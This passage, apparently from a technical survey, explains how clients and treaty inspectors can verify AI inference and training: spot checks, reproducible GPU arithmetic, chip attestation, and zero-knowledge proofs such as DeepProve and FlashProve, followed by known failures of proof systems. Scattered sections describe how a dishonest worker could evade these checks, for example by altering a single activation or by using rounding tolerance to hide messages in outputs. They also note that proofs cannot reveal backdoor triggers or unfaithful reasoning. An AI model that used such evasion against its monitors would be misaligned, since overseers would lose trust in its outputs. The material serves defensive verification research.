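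Sampling works best against a worker who cheats often. If each job has a 1% chance of being checked, a worker who cheats once escapes 99% of the time, but the chance of cheating on 1,000 jobs without being caught is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

This makes sampling unsuitable where one undetected error would be catastrophic. Deterring a worker who stands to gain a million dollars from a single false answer would take a fine of more than 99 million dollars, so a fine set to deter workers from cheating to save a dollar would be far too small. Fines also cannot prevent hardware faults or deter an intruder who controls the worker's machine and has no deposit to lose. To be nearly certain of catching a single error, the client has to recheck nearly every job before relying on the result.

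Researchers have also considered deterrence for agreements between rival states to restrain AI development. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, models the owner of a monitored data centre as a *covert adversary*, who cheats wherever the checks leave a gap and complies only when detection is likely.

### Spot checks inside a neural network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, sample parts of a single computation instead of whole jobs. They consider *inference*, which means running a trained model on an input. A neural network works in layers. Each value in a layer, called an *activation*, is a weighted sum of activations from the layer before, passed through a fixed function. If the incoming activations are 2 and 3, the weights are 4 and −1, and the function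 replaces negative numbers with 0, the result is 8 − 3 = 5. The check works as follows:

1. Before the client's first query, someone it trusts publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The worker runs the model and sends the output, with a hash-tree commitment to all the activations.
3. The client picks an output value at random. The worker opens the activations and weights that produced it, and the client redoes the sum.
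4. The client picks one of those activations at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input, which it already knows.

Checking scattered activations instead would often miss a substituted model, because the discrepancies tend to appear only in the late layers.

For Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the worker committed to the activations in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds on the same computer. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals the weights and activations that the worker opens.

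The method is mainly meant to catch a provider who quietly runs a cheaper model. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it was made from, and found measurable differences along the paths they sampled. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the committed weights, but none came close to fitting on any of about 3.5 million paths. A worker can evade detection better than the attacks tested by changing one activation in a layer of N and computing everything after that honestly. Only a path through that activation exposes the change, so a single path catches it with probability at most 1/N. One layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations, so by the deterrence condition, the fine would have to be more than 4,095 times the gain. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

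Another approach suits users who already hide their prompts from the worker with a method for computing on concealed data. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) mix a few extra *tokens*, the word pieces a language model reads and writes, into the prompt at random places. The extra tokens do not affect the real ones, and the user has a table that a trusted party computed in advance, listing the scores the right model produces for them. Like the decoys of Chung and colleagues, the extra tokens work because the worker cannot tell them from the real input.

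When the right model produced the scores, they were within 10.91 of the table on the distance measure used, a difference due to rounding. The closest substitute, the same model after one more training step, was 471 away. A worker who wants to process only the extra tokens has to guess where they are, and with three among 100 real tokens, the chance of guessing correctly is about one in 177,000. But a worker who leaves out one token at random goes unnoticed 97% of the time, although this saves little computation. Pal and colleagues also propose a variant with added noise, which was about 15 times faster than a cryptographic proof for one pass through Llama-2-7B. In both versions, most of the overhead comes from hiding the prompt, so checking adds little overhead only for users who want the privacy anyway.

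*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning, including training. The state of a model in training takes up many gigabytes. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, so doing this after every step would be slow. Instead, the workers save and hash the state at, say, 20 points. The referee finds the first point where the hashes differ, and the workers rerun only the stretch before it, with finer checkpoints. They repeat this until one training step is left, which takes less than 6% of the original work. The referee then finds the first operation within that step on which the workers differ, such as a matrix multiplication, and runs it. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

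### Why honest workers disagree

All these checks compare two runs of the same computation, but two runs of an AI model often differ even when both are done honestly. Computers store a model's numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

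A GPU can divide a long sum among many small processors. Servers process requests from many users together in a *batch*, and *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the batch's size affects the order of addition. When a request is alone, the GPU may split its sum to keep all the processors busy, computing (a + b) + (c + d). Four requests provide enough work without splitting, so the GPU computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Different models of GPU also add in different orders, some of which are fixed in the chip.

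A language model chooses each token by comparing scores, and every later token depends on that choice. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, traced one case in which repeated runs of the same request diverged. At step 280, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidate tokens and changed the rest of the answer. When the other requests in the batch changed, ordinary batching produced identical outputs in only 52.59% of comparisons.

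In refereed delegation, bisection would lead the referee to a harmless rounding difference, and an honest worker could lose its deposit. A client that checks a sample of jobs would also fine honest workers. One answer is to tolerate small differences. In *TAO* (2025), the search narrows a dispute to one operation on which the results differ by more than rounding should allow. The referee then checks that operation against a mathematical bound on rounding errors or, if the bound is too loose, asks a committee to vote. But Cankaya warns that a dishonest worker could use the tolerance to hide messages in a model's output or to run unreported computations.

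### Making inference reproducible

The stricter approach is to make honest runs agree in every bit. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab published GPU routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that these routines slowed inference by 61.5% and describes a faster version for the serving software SGLang.

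Such routines slow down every request in a batch, even if only one has to be reproducible. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 931 tokens per second in SGLang with 11 ordinary requests, and about 415 when one of the 11 had to be reproducible. Their system generates tokens the fast way, then replays them in a fixed order for the requests that need it and redoes any that differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, describes new routines that do not depend on the batch. Serving software also chooses among routines according to the batch, a related problem that *Detent* (2026) deals with.

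Several systems keep the ordinary routines and instead control or record how the work is batched. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Qi and colleagues fix the number of requests in a batch and the space each one occupies. Cankaya leaves the serving software unchanged and has the worker record the batch size so that a checker can recreate the conditions.

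| Work | Reported cost of reproducibility |
|---|---|
| LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | grows with the share of requests that need it |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | "minimal" |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 ms per generation step, against 19.4 ms for ordinary serving and 88.4 ms for batch-independent routines |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.5% to 0.8% more delay than ordinary batching in PyTorch |
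| Cankaya | one extra number to record for each pass through the model |

The baselines differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the overhead clearly fell during 2026. Most of these guarantees hold only for one model of GPU with fixed software. That is enough for a client that rechecks samples on matching hardware, but rival workers may own different machines. For such workers, Arun and colleagues wrote a library that forces the same order of additions on different Nvidia GPUs. With the library, inference on an 8-billion-weight Llama model took about twice as long as usual, and models spread over several GPUs were not yet supported.

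Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It reproduced a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights, bit for bit. A client can therefore check a GPU's results without owning that GPU, if the worker discloses its hardware and software. A few routines still cannot be reproduced, because they add numbers in whatever order the processors finish.

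### Hardware attestation

A client can also rely on a chip instead of checking the computation. Many server processors and some GPUs can run a program in a protected area, whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code it has loaded. It then signs a statement, called an *attestation*, with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The statement usually contains:

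- the hash of the program, which can also cover a model's weights
- the version of the chip's own internal software
- a random number from the client, which shows that the statement is new
- a public key that the program has just generated, so that the client can recognize its later messages.

The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates and compares the hash with the one it expects. The program then runs at close to normal speed, because the chip does not have to prove each step. The client needs no second worker and does not have to repeat any work, and rounding differences do not matter.

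An attestation gives the hash of the program that the chip loaded, and the client infers from the chip's design that the output came from that program. The trusted base therefore includes the chip's circuits, its internal software, and how the manufacturer creates and guards the keys. A manufacturer that misused its keys could attest to anything, which matters if the client and the worker are rival states and the manufacturer is based in one of them. The client must also know that the hash belongs to the program it wants.

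The protected area also has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner. In 2025 several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on widely used processors by attaching fairly cheap equipment to the memory. Some of the attacks recovered keys that sign attestations. With such a key, a worker can produce valid attestations for a program that no protected chip is running, until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key. Chip makers responded that they had not designed these products to resist physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears remote intruders. But an untrusted worker that owns the machine has the physical access these attacks require, so the client also has to trust whoever controls access to the hardware.

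## Proving which model produced an output, 2017 to 2026

People who use an AI model over the internet cannot see which model answers them. A routing service that passes requests on to other companies can quietly use a cheaper model than it advertises, and an intruder on the server can alter the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that even a good reply is not reliable evidence of which model wrote it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

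A client who trusts a chip's maker and whoever guards the machine can use the chip's attestation to check which model produced an output. *Provable inference* requires neither kind of trust. The worker publishes a commitment to a model's weights, then attaches to each reply a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. The proofs are usually zero-knowledge, so a company can keep its weights secret.

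### Proving a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies them by tables of weights, with a few other functions in between. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*.

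A finite field has no numbers between 0 and 1, so the worker first converts the model to whole numbers. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) multiplies every value by a power of two and rounds. With a scale of 256, the weight 0.37 becomes 95 and the activation 1.5 becomes 384. Their product, 36,480, contains the scale twice, so the worker divides it by 256, which gives 142 with a remainder of 128. The proof shows that 142 · 256 + 128 = 36,480 and, by a table lookup, that the remainder is between 0 and 255. The result represents 142/256, or about 0.555, the product of 0.37 and 1.5.

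Most of the work in a forward pass is matrix multiplication. Freivalds's check would expose a wrong product, but the client would need both tables. Here one of them is secret, and the other is an intermediate result that the client never sees. Sum-check gets around this by reducing the whole product to a claim about one number from each table. The matrices from the Freivalds example show how. With rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, three short formulas give all their entries:

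$$A(i,k)=1+2i+k,\qquad B(k,j)=5+2k+j,\qquad C(i,j)=19+24i+3j+4ij.$$

For instance, C(1,1) is 50. (Larger tables have similar formulas, with one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers.) If C = AB, then

$$C(i,j)=A(i,0)\,B(0,j)+A(i,1)\,B(1,j)$$

for all four entries. Both sides have degree at most 1 in i and in j, so they must also agree everywhere else. The client can therefore pick a random point, say i = 2 and j = 3 modulo 101, where C is 100. The worker now has to prove that

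$$A(2,0)\,B(0,3)+A(2,1)\,B(1,3)=5\cdot 8+6\cdot 10=100.$$

This is a sum over 0 and 1, as sum-check requires. The worker sends g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k², and the client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. The client then picks the challenge 4 and computes g(4) = 144, which is 43 modulo 101. It only remains to check that A(2,4) · B(4,3) = 43 modulo 101. The true values are 9 and 16, and their product is 144, so the claim holds. If the worker had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of C, then C(2,3) would have been 5, and the worker would have had to prove that the sum was 5 when it is 100.

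For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the sum has 4,096 terms and sum-check takes 12 rounds. The worker still has to multiply the matrices, which takes about n³ steps with the textbook method for n-by-n matrices, but the proof adds only about n² steps. This way of proving matrix products comes from Thaler's 2013 refinement of the layer-by-layer protocol.

The number from B comes from the weights, so the worker opens its commitment to them at that point. The number from A is a claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The proof can therefore run backwards through the model, from the scores to the prompt, which the client knows. Wang instead proves each layer separately and merges the proofs by recursion. To show that one component's output is the next one's input, Wang compares the two tables at a random point, like the fingerprints of two files.

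### Softmax, square roots and the choice of tokens

A transformer also needs functions that are not made of additions and multiplications. In *attention*, the step that lets each token draw on earlier ones, the model gives every earlier token a score and uses a function called *softmax* to turn the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Softmax replaces each score x by eˣ and divides by the total. Fields have no exponential function, so the worker looks up the values in a table and proves the lookups. To keep the tables small, it can split each score into a whole number and a fraction, with a table for each. For −3.25, it looks up e⁻³ ≈ 0.0498 and e⁻⁰·²⁵ ≈ 0.7788 and multiplies them to get 0.0388.

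A worker can compute a square root outside the proof and prove only that the result is correct. Transformers use square roots in *normalization*, which keeps the numbers in a standard range by dividing each list by its root mean square. For the list 3, 4, 5, 6, the squares add to 86, and dividing by 4 gives 21 with a remainder of 2. In Wang's method, the worker adds 1 to the 21 for numerical stability and supplies the root, rounded down to 4. The proof only has to show that 4² ≤ 22 < 5².

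The reply also depends on how the worker picks tokens from the model's scores. If the rule is to pick the highest-scoring token, the worker proves that no other score is higher. But most services pick tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so a worker who controls the random numbers can steer the reply. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, the worker can keep drawing until it gets "no" and truthfully prove that the model can produce this answer. To prevent this, both sides have to fix the random numbers beforehand. For example, the worker can commit to a secret number before the client sends another, and both then use a hash of the two.

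### Long contexts and floating-point numbers

In attention, the model compares each token with itself and all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,024 tokens needs 524,800 comparisons, and a text 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many. The model repeats these comparisons many times in every layer, and each one requires an exponential. A GPU computes an exponential very quickly, but a proof needs lookups for each one.

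Attestable, a company launched in August 2026, says its system handles 16,000 tokens. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company had released nothing by 12 August that would let outsiders rerun its benchmarks. It also had not named its proof system, so nobody could review the system's soundness.

Floating-point computations are hard to prove because GPUs round after every operation, while the proofs use field arithmetic, which is exact. A worker could prove each rounding step separately, but the short proof for matrix products would no longer work, because the rounded C is not exactly AB. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that earlier proof systems for machine learning therefore all convert the model to whole numbers. The resulting proofs cover a slightly different computation from the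 one a GPU normally performs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference acceptable for inference, but it matters if a provider serves the ordinary model and later proves the whole-number version, because the two will sometimes produce different tokens. Even two runs of the ordinary model by an honest provider can differ. The provider can serve the whole-number version to everyone, or the client can tolerate small discrepancies, but that tolerance gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat.

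### From SafetyNets to zkLLM

In 2017 Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg of New York University published SafetyNets, which applied the layer-by-layer protocol to neural networks. It proved that outputs were correct for networks with three or four layers that recognized handwritten digits and speech, with little extra work for either side. Comparisons are awkward in a finite field, so the networks squared their activations instead of replacing negative numbers with 0, as is common. The client also had to know the weights, so SafetyNets did not suit companies that wanted to keep their models private.

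General-purpose proof systems could hide the weights but needed much more computation. In *The Cost of Intelligence* (January 2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues measured the time and memory that six such systems, including Groth16, needed for simple networks of increasing size and depth. They concluded that practical use required a system built specifically for machine learning.

These systems improved quickly. A compiler called ZKML took about an hour to prove an output of a version of the language model GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In 2024 zkLLM proved a forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights, 160 times as many, in under 15 minutes. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* attributes this speed to a lookup method for large tables of numbers, a special protocol for attention, and software that runs both in parallel on a GPU.

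Fifteen minutes was still far too slow for a chatbot. Proving was also slow on ordinary processors; noze cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a single core. Also in 2025, Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, so that the final proof would stay the same size regardless of the model's depth.

### DeepProve

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the first system that efficiently proves a complete reply, with all its tokens. According to the paper, zkLLM covered only certain components of inference, such as softmax, and zkGPT (2025) covered only part of the computation for a single token.

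A language model writes one token at a time, so a circuit that imitates it directly has to process one token, then two, then three, and so on. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that means processing 500,500 tokens in total. Models normally avoid this repetition by storing intermediate results, but the proof would then have to show that the stored values were read correctly, which also takes a lot of computation.

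DeepProve instead starts from the finished text. The worker generates the reply in the usual way and then proves that the sequence is correct. This is possible because a transformer can process a finished text in one forward pass, which gives the scores at every position. For each position, the proof only has to show that the next token in the text is one the model would have chosen.

The rest of DeepProve uses sum-check and lookups to prove all the operations in two models, GPT-2 and Google's small open model Gemma 3. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, so a 300-token reply from Gemma 3 takes about three and a half minutes to prove. This is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems, and checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the work among several machines. The conversion to whole numbers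 caused no significant loss of accuracy.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. One of the researchers, Alessandro Chiesa, had also worked on the vnTinyRAM circuit. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion weights.

| Step | Who does it | Reported cost |
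|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | worker, once | about 39 minutes, covers about 16 million requests |
| Download the commitment | client, once | 6.5 MB |
| Prove replies | worker | about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores |
| Download a proof | client, for each request | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Check a proof | client, for each request | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |

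Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That is more than 5,000 times slower than FlashProve, although the two systems may not have run on the same hardware.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, credits three design choices for the speed. The first takes advantage of the fact that Maverick is a *mixture of experts*. Half of its layers contain many alternative sets of weights, and the model uses only a few of these sets for each token. About 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are active per token, and the worker's effort grows with the number of active weights rather than the total.

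The worker also proves finished requests in batches. A batch of 24 takes about 3 minutes and 45 seconds, or 111 tokens a second. A request proved alone takes only about one minute, but at 17 tokens a second it needs more than six times as much GPU time per token. Finally, the software loads the weights from the computer's main memory one segment at a time, because 400 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 200 gigabytes and would not fit in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory.

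FlashProve is a SNARK built from hash functions, in the same family as STARKs, and Anthropic expects it to resist quantum computers. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is enough for a short question and answer but not for a long document or an AI agent that works for hours.

The main obstacle to routine use is the worker's extra computation. The team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running the same model on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested, so a provider that proved every reply would need about 72 to 94 additional GPUs for each one serving users. This is still far less than the factor of roughly 10,000 for arbitrary programs, probably in large part because matrix products are much easier to prove than a processor's instructions.

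### A checker verified in Lean

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team stated and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean. The release includes a fast C++ checker, which clients would normally use, and a slow Lean checker, which is proved to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two checkers agreed on every test proof.

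Pogorelec reports that Anthropic acknowledges gaps in the system. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team does not promise that all three match. People have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended claims, and the release includes an interactive tool to help. The C++ checker agrees with the Lean one on test proofs, but that is weaker than a proof that they always agree. A client with a lot at stake could run both checkers.

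No part of the program that writes the proofs has been formally verified. This is less serious for the client, because soundness must hold whatever the worker runs. A bug in it could make honest replies fail the check or leak information about the weights, so the risk falls mostly on the provider. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

### What an accepted proof shows

A client who accepts a proof of inference knows that the committed weights turn this input into this output. The commitment is only a string of characters, so someone, such as an auditor who has seen the weights, still has to connect it with a particular model.

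The input also includes any instructions that the provider adds before the user's message. A provider could use the right model and secretly instruct it to recommend a sponsor's products. The proof would still be valid, so the client needs to know the entire input, or at least have a commitment to the part it cannot see.

The proof does not show that the answer is true or safe. If the committed model invents a court case, the proof for that reply is as valid as the proof for a correct one. If someone trained the model to behave badly when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the proof for the resulting output will also be valid. When a reply contains written reasoning, the proof shows that the weights produced this text, but not that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

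### Testing the model that people use

A proof of inference is more informative when the client knows something else about the committed model, such as its test score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses these proofs to connect a published test result to the model in service. The provider runs the model on the test questions, proves each answer, and publishes the results with the proofs, which all contain the same hash of the model's weights. If the proof for a later reply contains this hash, the user knows that the reply came from the model that earned the published score.

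South and colleagues tried this on small models, including image classifiers and a small copy of GPT-2 that answered a sample of programming problems. For a standard test of handwritten digits, all the proofs and the key for checking them took up less than 100 megabytes.

Larger tests are now feasible. At FlashProve's reported speed, one H100 could prove 1,000 answers, each 1,024 tokens long including the prompt, in about 2.6 hours. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and a client using a single processor thread could check them in just under six hours.

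A provider may not want to publish every answer, because competitors could use the answers to train a copy of the model. It can instead publish only the score, with a proof that it checked all the individual proofs and calculated the score correctly. This hides information that an auditor might want. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose overall accuracy looks good although it works much better on white and male faces. The score also depends on the choice of test questions. If the provider trained the model on those questions, the score will be misleadingly high even though the proof is valid.

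The provider can send replies immediately and prove them later, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". A user or auditor can also challenge the provider to prove only selected replies. Proving only 1% of replies cuts FlashProve's overhead from 72–94 extra GPUs per serving GPU to less than one. Because this checks only a sample, a single substituted reply will usually go unnoticed. The provider also has to keep the records needed to prove any reply the auditor might choose.

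### Rules on AI development

One possible use of provable inference, according to Anthropic, is to check whether governments are keeping an agreement to slow AI development. If a data centre can show that its chips are busy running existing models, those chips cannot also be training a new one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules that the United States, China and others might adopt. Under these rules, developers would have to commit to every saved version of a model and its training data, without revealing them, and could use only models on an approved list, even internally. Proofs of inference could then show that a reply came from a model on the list.

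However, a proof covers only the computation it describes. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 GPUs, and the replies its owner reports account for the work of 700. Even if every reply has a valid proof, the other 300 GPUs could be training a model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that inspectors therefore also need a way to account for undeclared computation. Lui distinguishes "inference-only" verification, which could support a complete pause on training, from *training verification*, which would check that training stays within agreed limits. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui argues against putting most technical and political effort into the inference-only approach.

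### Proofs of training

In each cycle of training, the model processes a batch of examples, a *backward pass* calculates how each weight should change to reduce the errors, and the program updates the weights. A proof has to cover all three steps, and a large training run has millions of cycles. At zkLLM's speed of 15 minutes for one forward pass, proving a million forward passes would take more than 28 years, even without the backward passes and updates.

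Researchers have proved single training updates. The University of Waterloo group behind zkLLM needed about one minute per update for networks with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds per update for a model with 13 billion weights, but it covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a whole training run has an overhead of about 500,000 times the original computation.

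In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the trainer's overhead to a few percent. Their design proves only a random sample of the run and has the trainer commit to the rest:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the training data and the initial weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results from every layer and add the hashes to a chain. Devices that the auditor trusts hash the data passing between the machines.
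3. After the auditor has signed the end of the chain, so that the developer can no longer change it, random numbers determine which steps the developer has to prove.
4. For each of these steps, the developer reloads the saved weights and repeats the computation on a GPU. It then uses a zkVM to prove that the results match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen calculations within the step are correct.

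Without the devices on the network, the developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The zkVM would have special circuits for the GPU's own floating-point formats, so the proof would cover the actual calculation rather than an integer version of it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want developers to prove statements about the whole run, for example that its total computation stayed below a limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators rely on developers to report the number.

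The estimated overhead is $2 million to $10 million for a model with 405 billion weights and a $100 million training budget. Most of it comes from making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable. The developer would also keep the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up about 81 terabytes. The estimate excludes the work of producing the proofs, and it extrapolates from measurements on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs. One common way of dividing a large model among GPUs would lose 64% to 89% of its communication bandwidth with today's repeatable settings, so someone would have to write new software for it.

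The comparison with the factor of 500,000 is also uneven, because sampling gives a weaker guarantee than proving every step. A developer who falsified only a few steps would probably escape detection.

The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning after the main training run, or training spread over several data centres, all of which are increasingly important in the most capable models. It also cannot detect training on chips outside the monitored cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. They estimate that special-purpose verification chips, the main alternative, would take six to ten years.

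## Failures of cryptographic proof systems, 2018 to 2026

A cryptographic proof of inference or any other computation depends on the protocol, the way it generates random challenges, its numerical parameters, the circuit, the program that the proof is about, and assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Since 2018, researchers have found serious faults in most of these, sometimes in systems that protected large sums of money.

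### The Zcash setup

Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, can hide who pays whom and how much. Each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that it creates no new money. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza designed the proof system Zcash first used, a faster variant of Pinocchio. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found that this variant was unsound.

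Pinocchio's security depends on which hidden values the setup publishes, because a worker can only combine the values it has. Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) explains that the setup for Zcash's variant of Pinocchio also produced some values that an honest worker never used. With them, a dishonest worker could get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of another. An attacker could have used this to create unlimited counterfeit coins undetected. Zcash's software left the extra values out of the keys it distributed, but they appeared in the public transcript of the ceremony where several people jointly generated the keys.

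The company took the transcript offline and said it had deleted it by accident. Only four people knew the real reason. In October 2018 a planned upgrade removed the flaw by switching Zcash to Groth16, and the company disclosed the flaw in February 2019.

Experts had missed the flaw for years, partly because the variant had no security proof of its own. Its designers relied mainly on Pinocchio's proof and on the similarity between the two systems. Parno had noted this in 2015, after finding a different mistake in the same paper. The company's own attempt at a proof did not expose the flaw either. The company found no sign of counterfeiting. Part of its evidence was that no more money had left the hidden pool than had entered it, but counterfeit coins could still have been inside.

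### Predictable challenges

A common mistake in using the Fiat–Shamir transform is to leave something out of the hash that replaces the client's random challenge. Suppose the phone in the matrix example let the server compute the random vector by hashing A and B, but not C. The server would then know r = (1, 2) before it chose C, and could send the forged row (45, 49). In 2023 Quang Dao and colleagues reported similar omissions in dozens of implementations. To fix the problem, the software only has to hash everything the challenge is supposed to depend on.

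In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the Fiat-Shamir transform can fail even when applied correctly. Cryptographers already knew of such failures, but only in protocols designed to fail. Their attack works on a standard protocol, which combines the layer-by-layer method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum with a commitment to the worker's private data.

Security proofs for the Fiat-Shamir transform assume a random oracle, which no circuit can contain, but real systems use a hash function that a circuit can compute. Khovratovich and colleagues built a circuit that computes the same hash used to generate the challenges for proofs about that circuit. This lets a worker produce an accepted proof of a false output. They can build such a circuit for any hash function. They can also turn any ordinary circuit into one that always gives the same outputs but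 lets a worker produce an accepted proof of any output it chooses. A client could not detect this by testing the new circuit's outputs.

The attack therefore threatens clients who accept both the program and the proof from the same untrusted party. A client who chooses the program is much less exposed. Another defence is to use a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute, but this conflicts with recursion, in which the circuit checks other proofs and so must recompute their challenges.

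Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situations in which the attack works "still highly contrived" and does not expect practical attacks to follow. That is probably right for programs not written with the attack in mind. But a general proof that the transform is safe for every protocol and program is now impossible, so designers have to argue separately that each use is safe.

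### The refuted conjectures

In STARKs and other hash-based systems, the number of spot-checks in the low-degree test determines how likely a forgery is to go undetected. For years, many designers relied on an unproven conjecture to choose that number.

The test compares the number of coefficients with the length of the table. In the FRI example, a polynomial with four coefficients filled a table of eight values, so the *rate* ρ was 1/2. Suppose a false table differs from every suitable polynomial in at least a fraction δ of its entries. Roughly speaking, each spot-check then misses the problem with probability 1 − δ, and q spot-checks all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^q. A larger δ means fewer checks and a shorter proof. Mathematicians had proved that the test works for δ up to about 1 − √ρ, and the conjecture extended this almost to 1 − ρ. The chance of missing a false table after q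 spot-checks is therefore about

$$\rho^{\,q/2}\ \text{ with the proved bound, but}\quad \rho^{\,q}\ \text{ with the conjectured one.}$$

For a rate of 1/2 and an error probability of $2^{-100}$, the proved bound requires 200 spot-checks, while the conjecture requires only 100.

In late 2025, three papers published within about a week of each other showed that the conjecture is false near the upper end of this range. One of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), disproved versions that FRI and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR rely on. It proposed weaker replacements, but also showed that proving these in a strong enough form would settle long-open questions about error-correcting codes. Soon afterwards, *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) reported further problems for systems that use small fields.

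The practical loss was moderate. According to Mohnblatt's *Proximity Gaps* (2025), moving to the nearest unrefuted parameters makes proofs at most 2% to 3% longer. Moving to parameters that are fully proven secure roughly doubles proof length and checking time. The worker's effort hardly changes in either case.

The Ethereum Foundation decided to require the proved bounds. Kadianakis warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, making forgery about a million times easier. The foundation wrote soundcalc, a program that calculates each zkVM's security from the latest theorems and known attacks. As a step toward its target of 128 bits, it asked developers for 100 provable bits and proofs of at most 600 kilobytes by the end of May 2026. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the 128-bit deadline from the end of the year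 to early December. They also asked each team for a paper explaining how its system fits together, with a security argument for the whole, because parts that are sound separately can be unsound in combination.

### Missing constraints

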